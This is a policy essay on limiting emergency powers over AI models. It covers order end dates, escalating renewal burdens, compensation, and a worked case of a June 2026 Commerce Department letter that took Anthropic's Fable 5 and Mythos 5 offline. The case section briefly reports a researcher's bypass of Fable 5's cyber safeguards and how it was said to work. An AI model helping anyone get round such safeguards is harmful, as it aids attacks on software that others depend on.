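When the pandemic began, a Michigan statute already ended a governor's emergency after 28 days unless the legislature extended it. When legislators refused an extension at the end of April 2020, Governor Gretchen Whitmer relied on a 1945 statute with no time limit. On October 2, the state's supreme court held that the older statute gave the governor too much legislative power, and that her emergency had been unlawful since April.

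Within days, the state health department issued new mask rules and limits on gatherings under yet another law. The Mackinac Center's *Trump, Whitmer and the problem of emergency powers* (2026) counts 30 Michigan laws that give officials emergency powers. The center's legal arm helped bring the case, so it isn't neutral, but it finds the same pattern in the actions of a president of the other party. After the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs, he kept most of them under other laws, according to The Business Times' *How Congress can give Americans what they want*.

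An AI agency could likewise turn to an older law when an order expires, unless the statute requires it to use only the statute's own procedure, as the FRONTIER Act would. A statute should also bar a second emergency order against the same model based on facts the agency already knew. Otherwise, an official could let one order lapse and issue an identical one days later.

Legislators in 45 states proposed more than 300 measures to limit governors' powers in 2021, according to Reason's *The Lockdown Showdown* (2022). Pennsylvania's reform was among the strictest. Governors there had been able to renew a 90-day emergency indefinitely, and the state's supreme court had ruled in 2020 that the legislature couldn't end one without the governor's signature. In May 2021, voters amended the constitution so that an emergency ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it.

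Schwab (2026), in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, thinks the states overcorrected. He distinguishes principled constraints, which make a governor more accountable, from "structural disablements", which leave her unable to respond to a crisis, and he puts most of the reforms in the second group. The distinction is useful, but the same rule can belong to either group depending on the emergency. A 21-day limit is a constraint when legislators can meet and vote within three weeks, but it becomes a disablement if a flood has closed the capital. An emergency order on AI would rarely keep a legislature from meeting, so a short limit is easier to defend there. The more likely danger is that legislators won't understand the evidence and will let an order lapse through neglect.

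The states' experience also supports writing the limits early. Michigan's legislature passed eight bills to limit emergency powers in 2022, and Governor Whitmer vetoed them all. An executive who has a power can usually block attempts to take it back. Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, fears that worry about catastrophic AI will lead state and federal officials to treat emergency powers as normal before any emergency occurs, and he wants reforms to prevent this. He is right about the timing, and lawmakers should put the limits in the statute that grants the power.

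### Renewing the order

An end date should reflect how long the reason for the order will last. The operators need 30 days to repair their systems, so a year-long order would be hard to justify. At $30 million a day, keeping the model offline for 60 days after the repairs were complete would cost the company and its customers $1.8 billion.

If the official wants to renew the order after 14 days, she should write a new statement of reasons covering what her engineers have learned since she issued it. A statement she could have written on the first night doesn't justify continuing the order, because it doesn't explain what she has done with the 14 days. Presidents' yearly renewals of emergencies show how easily officials can repeat a formula instead of making a new judgment.

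The burden of justifying an emergency measure should also grow each time an official seeks to renew it. Ackerman proposes this for national emergencies, with a larger legislative majority required for each extension, but a legislature can't vote repeatedly on every AI model. An agency could instead have to satisfy a more demanding reviewer at each renewal.

| Time since the order | What keeps it in force | What the agency must show |
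|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 14 | The official's order, with a hearing within five days if the company asks | The facts known that night |
| Days 15 to 45 | A renewal signed by the head of the agency | What engineers have learned since, and how thoroughly they searched |
| Days 46 to 90 | A judge's approval after hearing both sides | Why neither a repair nor a milder measure has worked |
| After day 90 | An ordinary order, after a full hearing | The complete case, without relying on urgency |

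A heavier burden makes sense partly because a search that finds nothing is evidence that the model wasn't involved. Suppose that on the first day there was a 50 percent chance that the model had taken part in the intrusions. Engineers then search its logs with a method that would find proof 80 percent of the time if the model was involved and would never find false proof. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 17 percent. If a second, independent search also finds nothing, it falls to about 4 percent.

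The official learns much less from a poor search. If the search would have found proof only 20 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 44 percent. She should therefore have to state how likely her engineers were to find what they were looking for. Otherwise, an agency could keep an order in force by not searching thoroughly.

The longer an emergency order lasts, the more the agency should have to show about things it can find out, such as what the logs contain and whether a repair works. But experts who disagree about the odds of a catastrophe on the first day will probably still disagree on day 90, so a rule that required near-certainty by then would end sound orders along with mistaken ones.

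### Findings that end the order

The evidence file for the earlier halt stated what would reverse the decision. In an emergency order, those conditions should bind the agency. For example, the order against the model might end 48 hours after the grid regulator confirms that every large operator has installed the repair, unless the AI agency publishes a specific reason to continue. The AI agency shouldn't confirm the repairs itself, because it could then prolong the order by delaying confirmation.

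Officials can also lift an order in stages. If the company shows after ten days that it can reliably block the commands, officials could restore access for customers who don't need the model to control other software. Lifting the order region by region as operators finish wouldn't work, because an attacker could still reach the remaining operators from anywhere.

Some findings should end the order even though the danger remains. If criminals post the commands online, anyone can use them without the model. Keeping the model offline then protects very little, and the agency should concentrate on the repairs.

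### Accounts and compensation

When the order ends, somebody should find out whether it was right. California's recommendations include an investigation after each shutdown order. If the company has kept the weights, engineers can run the suspended version against a copy of the unrepaired control system and see whether it breaks in. This test can't show whether someone would have used the model for the attack, but it can show that the model was incapable of it.

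People outside the agency should do the work and publish their findings within a fixed time, say 60 days after the order ends. They should report mistaken refusals as well as mistaken orders, or the agency will learn to avoid only the errors that companies complain about. It may take years to establish whether the agency is careful, because a single report won't reveal much about its general competence. If investigators found two mistakes in ten orders, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent.

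Whether to compensate companies is a harder question. A company whose product is suspended by mistake has borne a loss for everyone else's protection, and it seems fair for taxpayers to share the cost. In the earlier suspension example, full compensation would average $60 million per order. That is small compared with a $100 billion disaster, but an official worried about the bill might hesitate in an emergency. Companies would also have an incentive to exaggerate their losses.

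One solution is for the government to pay a capped share of the company's losses if investigators find that the first order was mistaken, and nothing if the company withheld logs. The government would pay all of the losses for each day the order stayed in force after the condition for lifting it was met. The official could then act quickly without much fear of the cost, but a ten-day delay in lifting the order could cost the government $300 million. The money should come from the general treasury, since an agency that paid from its own budget might have to dismiss the engineers it needs.

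### When the danger doesn't end

All of this assumes that the danger will pass. Operators can repair a flaw in 30 days, but later models may find more. If AI models keep becoming more capable, the agency may always have a dangerous model to deal with.

Short orders can then add up to a permanent emergency. Suppose five companies each release four models a year, as in the earlier example, and the agency suspends each model for 30 days. On average, one or two models would be under an emergency order at any moment, even though every order expired on time. Legislators who reviewed each order separately would see nothing wrong.

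On December 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a speech to the Senate, though he didn't invoke any legal power. Cato Institute's *No, Senator Sanders, There's Not an AI National Emergency* replies that such claims could make people ignore a real emergency later. Even if one doesn't share Cato's optimism about AI, the label is a problem because progress in AI, and so any emergency declared over it, has no expected end.

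Meryl Justin Chertoff of Georgetown Law told Reason that an emergency eventually goes from "an acute issue to a chronic one", which calls for legislation. A chronic danger can be as serious as an acute one, but by then officials have had time to hold a hearing, so its severity doesn't excuse them from holding one.

This suggests that, for AI, the agency should have to propose an ordinary regulation when it issues its third emergency order on the same ground within a year, or when any order reaches 90 days. By the third order, the danger is no longer a surprise, and the agency knows enough to describe it in general terms. The agency should then have six months to take public comment and finish the regulation. After that, it could still act before a hearing against a new kind of danger, but it could do so against the same danger only if a model threatened harm before a hearing could take place.

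If the agency needs a new statute, the legislature may fail to pass one. Letting the emergency power lapse would then expose the public to a danger that may be growing, while extending it would let the executive govern without the legislature. Requiring a vote on the agency's proposal within 60 days would at least make legislators take a position. The power should lapse if they reject the proposal, because elected representatives will have considered the danger and accepted it. It should also lapse if they don't vote, since otherwise the president's allies could preserve it by preventing a vote. The agency could still restrict particular models through ordinary hearings if it had the ordinary powers to do so. A legislature should therefore grant those powers at the same time as the emergency ones.

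Moving an emergency measure into ordinary law can also make it permanent. Voigt argues that emergency rules in ordinary statutes tend to stay there, while a constitution's emergency provisions give some assurance that the measures are temporary. A discussion draft in Congress addresses this with a general end date, under which its audit and transparency duties for AI companies would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

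That approach suits a power to act without a hearing better than it suits a duty to report test results. If Congress were deadlocked in the third year, the reports would stop just when more capable models made them most useful. A compulsory review every three years would be enough for reporting duties, which would stay in force unless Congress repealed them.

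## A worked case: the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to take two models offline the same night. He acted under export control law, which requires officials to give much less justification than the safety laws described above do.

### Eighteen days

Anthropic had released Fable 5 on June 9. It was a public version of Mythos 5, which the company had kept from general release because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. Fable 5 had safeguards to stop ordinary customers from using it to find such weaknesses. The Miami Herald reported that, according to a person close to the company, the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

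Lutnick's letter arrived three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It required Anthropic to get a license before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, anywhere in the world. The term includes people living in the United States who are neither citizens nor lawful residents, so it covered some of Anthropic's staff. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't sort its customers by nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

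The company's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that let certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a license. It did not ease the controls on Fable 5. On June 30, he withdrew the controls on both models.

### A private letter with immediate effect

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the department confidentially notifies one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department regularly uses such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese buyers who may be involved in weapons programs. Secrecy is easy to defend in those cases because a public warning might help the buyer find another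 supplier. That defense doesn't fit an order covering every foreigner in the world, since there is no particular buyer to avoid warning.

The letter cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of its export regulations lets it require a license for an item that poses an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that Lutnick used a rule about a few countries to restrict people from every country. He also didn't say which military-intelligence use he feared.

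It is also unclear whether a company exports anything when its model answers a question from abroad, since the customer never receives the weights. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, cites three opinions from 2009 to 2014 in which the department advised that remote access to software isn't an export. Congress has been considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked it.

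The department could reply that access gives away the technology, because a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the finished program. Engineers can sometimes do that, but the export regulations still don't treat showing a foreigner the finished program as a release of the source code. The analogy favors Anthropic but isn't conclusive, because copying a model through its answers may be much easier than reconstructing source code. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese companies copy models this way.

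Export law is also poorly suited to the danger. An American criminal could have used a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards as easily as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, a hospital in Germany would have lost access while the American criminal kept it.

Commerce owed the company very little procedure. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the department's actions under the Act from most general law on agency procedure, including the duty to invite public comment and the right to challenge a decision in court as arbitrary. Commerce therefore doesn't normally have to claim "good cause" to skip notice and comment, as other agencies do, or connect its evidence to its decision, as *State Farm* requires of them. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, writing in Lawfare, describes the letter as a way to impose a license requirement immediately, without the delay of rulemaking.

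Even with the exemption, courts can probably still decide whether the department exceeded its statute or violated the Constitution. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its statute. Under section 4817, the government must also identify emerging technologies through an interagency process with public comment. Members of Congress asked about the department's compliance with interagency requirements on June 18 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, testified in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). The lack of review may be normal for is-informed letters, but that doesn't explain how the models came within section 4817.

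An exemption this wide is defensible when the letter concerns one suspicious buyer, but much harder to defend when the letter withdraws a product from hundreds of millions of people.

### A bypass, serious or trivial

Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter, so outsiders had to reconstruct the government's case from leaks. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) collects the main reports. A security researcher at Amazon apparently found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told US officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House cyber director, Sean Cairncross, reportedly told Anthropic's chief executive that the NSA had verified the bypass. A source told Semafor that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access. Kessler would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns, but insisted that the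 decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

If these reports are accurate, the government had a serious reason to act quickly. Anyone who knew a broad enough bypass could have used Fable 5 to find unknown flaws in widely used software and write code to exploit them. A hearing would have given attackers more time to collect such flaws, and no later order could have taken back what they had found. A Chinese intrusion would also explain why Lutnick relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown, which doubts much of the legal reasoning, accepts that this fear has a basis in the public record.

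Anthropic thought the flaw was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, known weaknesses, which the company claimed other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It added that every developer's safeguards have similar narrow gaps, so a rule that one gap justifies a recall would "essentially halt all new model deployments". More than 120 security and technology professionals asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

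Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the flaw minor, and it was partly guessing at what it had to rebut, since it could only say which report it believed had prompted the order. Its argument about halting every release is also incomplete. A flaw in a model's safeguards matters more when the model is more dangerous without them, and Fable 5 was unusually capable. The government could consistently tolerate a gap in a weaker model's safeguards and still act on the same gap in Fable 5's.

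The two sides therefore disagreed about a fact that engineers could have tested in a day or two. They could have given 100 unfamiliar programs with serious hidden flaws to Fable 5 with the bypass and to an older public model. If Fable 5 had found the flaws in 30 programs and the older model in 28, the bypass would have added little, and Anthropic would have been right. If Fable 5 had found them in 60, the government would have had a good reason to act. Perhaps government engineers ran such a test before June 12. If so, the government could have answered most of the company's statement by reporting the result in one sentence.

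### Marking the order

The marks below don't depend on who was right about the bypass.

| Duty | What the Commerce Department did | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Cited two provisions, without explaining why remote access is an export | Doubtful |
| Notice | Published no threshold beforehand and reportedly gave the company 90 minutes | Not met |
| Stated reasons | Gave none in the letter | Not met |
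| Evidence | Described the flaw orally, and met the company's engineers three days later | Partly met |
| Proportion | Restricted both models for all foreigners, without explaining why | Not met |
| Review | Offered a license application and talks, but apparently no hearing | Barely met |
| End date | Set none | Not met |
| Later account | Answered some of Congress's questions in July | Partly met |

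The order's mark for notice may be too harsh. If Bessent and Cairncross called before 5:21, Anthropic had some warning and perhaps a chance to reply. Only the people on those calls can check this, so officials should record such calls.

The department had the most to explain about whether including Mythos 5 was proportionate. The reported bypass concerned the safeguards on Fable 5, the public model, whereas Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 to selected users. Two weeks later, Lutnick let trusted partners have Mythos 5 back first. He could probably have exempted them on the first night, unless he had a reason to distrust them that he never gave.

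If the government really had approved Fable 5's release, the department also had to explain what had changed since the government tested the model. A newly discovered bypass would have been a good explanation. The aviation regulator gave this kind of explanation when it grounded the 737 MAX.

The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the controls applied "until further notice". Officials told Anthropic that they would lift the controls once the government's security concerns had been addressed (Fortune, 2026), but a company can hardly meet that condition by itself. The second letter was a little more informative. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes Lutnick's finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place".

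Lutnick also noted in the second letter that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The promise may have been harmless or even useful, but it went beyond repairing one flaw, and Anthropic made it while its newest products were offline and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A statutory ban on bargaining would have ruled it out.

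Kessler's testimony did little to settle these questions. He told Congress that another part of the department assesses models, and that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409. Representative Gregory Meeks complained that private letters were replacing rules that apply to everyone.

### An order that would have met the duties

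In his letter, Lutnick explained how to apply for a license and threatened criminal penalties. He could have justified the order in the same amount of space. The draft below relies on the same two provisions and assumes the reports about the bypass are true. It omits the suspected Chinese access, which officials might have needed to keep secret.

> To Anthropic, June 12, 2026, 5:21 p.m. Under 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1) and 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), Anthropic needs a license from 9 p.m. today to let foreign persons other than its employees use Fable 5. It needs no license while it blocks software analysis for every customer it has not vetted. This order does not cover Mythos 5. The department is treating remote use of Fable 5 as an export, which departs from its earlier opinions on remote access, and it will publish its reasons for the change by June 19. This week a researcher reported a way to make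 Fable 5 do cyber work that its safeguards should block. The National Security Agency has reproduced the method, which the government did not know of when it tested the model before release. A foreign military intelligence service could use the method to find unknown flaws in American systems, and no later order could recover what it found. Blocking only the reported method is not enough, because nobody has tested whether small changes to it would still work. Government engineers will show Anthropic's engineers the method at 7 p.m. today, and the public copy of this order omits it. Anthropic may ask the department to lift this order, and an official who took no part in it will hear both sides and reply in writing within five days. This order expires on June 26 at 5:21 p.m., or earlier if independent testers find that the method gives attackers no more help than other public models do. The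 department will renew this order only for new reasons and will publish an account of it by August 31. The contact for this order is [name and telephone number].

The fourth item reduces the harm most. Export law applies only to foreigners, but the department can waive the license requirement if the company removes the danger for everyone. People who used Fable 5 to draft letters or study chemistry could then have kept using it. Anthropic might not have been able to block software analysis by 9 p.m., though it already had cyber safeguards that many users found too broad. If it had failed, it would have had to take Fable 5 offline, as it did anyway.

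A security official might object that the second item tells attackers a bypass exists. But Anthropic told them that evening, and a restriction on software analysis would have made the knowledge much less useful. A government lawyer might object that the first item admits the department has changed its position, but a court would find the old opinions on the department's website anyway.

If nobody had reproduced the bypass, officials couldn't truthfully have written the second item, and they would have seen from the draft that they weren't ready to issue the order.

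### The Pentagon's designation in court

Another dispute between Anthropic and the government did reach the courts, and it gives some idea of what judges expect. The US Department of War wanted the company's Claude models "for all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label that allows the government to keep a supplier out of defense work. He used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

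In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The government's only explanation was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions that Anthropic was challenging. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that the government had largely given up its original claim that Anthropic could access its models once the military was using them. The government's remaining claim was that it couldn't trust a company that criticized it in the press.

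Lin found that officials' actions did not fit a real fear of sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, and afterwards his department kept negotiating a contract with the company. She concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. She also found that the government had not shown any urgency that would excuse it from hearing the company first. Her order left the department free to choose another supplier.

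The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other statute on September 25, by two votes to one. That statute required Hegseth to make several written findings, including that the risk was significant, that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available and that the matter was urgent. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted them all, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. In his view, Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude, and it was enough to let Anthropic respond afterwards. HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court pointed to the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute.

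Lin and Katsas disagreed partly because they applied statutes with different wording. Lin's covers an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system, while Katsas's covers "any person" who may "manipulate" one. Katsas held that this requires no bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read "manipulate" as hostile or deceptive, like the words around it. Otherwise, the government could designate any contractor that enforced terms it disliked.

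The courts also disagreed about urgency, and Lin seems to have the better argument. The department gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems, so it could probably have waited a week to hear the company. Katsas could answer that replacing software takes months, but a department at war has to stop adding more of it immediately. But that is a better reason to suspend new contracts for a week than to designate the company without a hearing.

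Even the more deferential court had written findings to examine, because the statute required them. Lutnick's letter would have given a judge no comparable findings to defer to.

Litigation was also too slow to help with an order like Commerce's. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April and took 200 days to decide the case. Lin issued a temporary injunction after 17 days but delayed its effect for seven more (Lin, 2026). At Lin's pace, relief from the Commerce order would have arrived six days after the order ended.

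The designation under the second statute remains in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing among other things that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Full courts seldom grant such requests, but Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thinks this one probably will, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

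### How far one case generalizes

This one case is enough to show that an American official can, in practice, get a widely used AI model taken offline in an evening without stating a reason, even if a court might later have found that he lacked the power.

We can't tell from one case how often this happens. Is-informed letters are confidential, and the public learned of this one because Anthropic announced it and Bloomberg obtained a copy. It may be the only case, or smaller developers may have received similar letters and complied without complaining publicly.

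Motive is just as hard to judge. Anthropic was already fighting the government in two courts, and some observers suspected that the Commerce Department was singling it out. Others will think that officials simply reacted to a frightening report. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how officials treated a rival whose model had a similar flaw. That comparison may well be possible, since Anthropic claims that every developer's safeguards have gaps.

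The quiet end of the episode also doesn't show whether the order was necessary. Better procedure might not have shortened the restrictions much, since the draft order would have expired on June 26, the day Lutnick began to relax the real one. Before then, its main benefit would have been keeping Fable 5 available for ordinary work and giving Anthropic a specific claim to test.

Congress could learn more by asking the department for a list of every is-informed letter it has sent to an AI developer, with the date, reason and outcome of each. The department could give the list to a committee in confidence if some letters are still sensitive.
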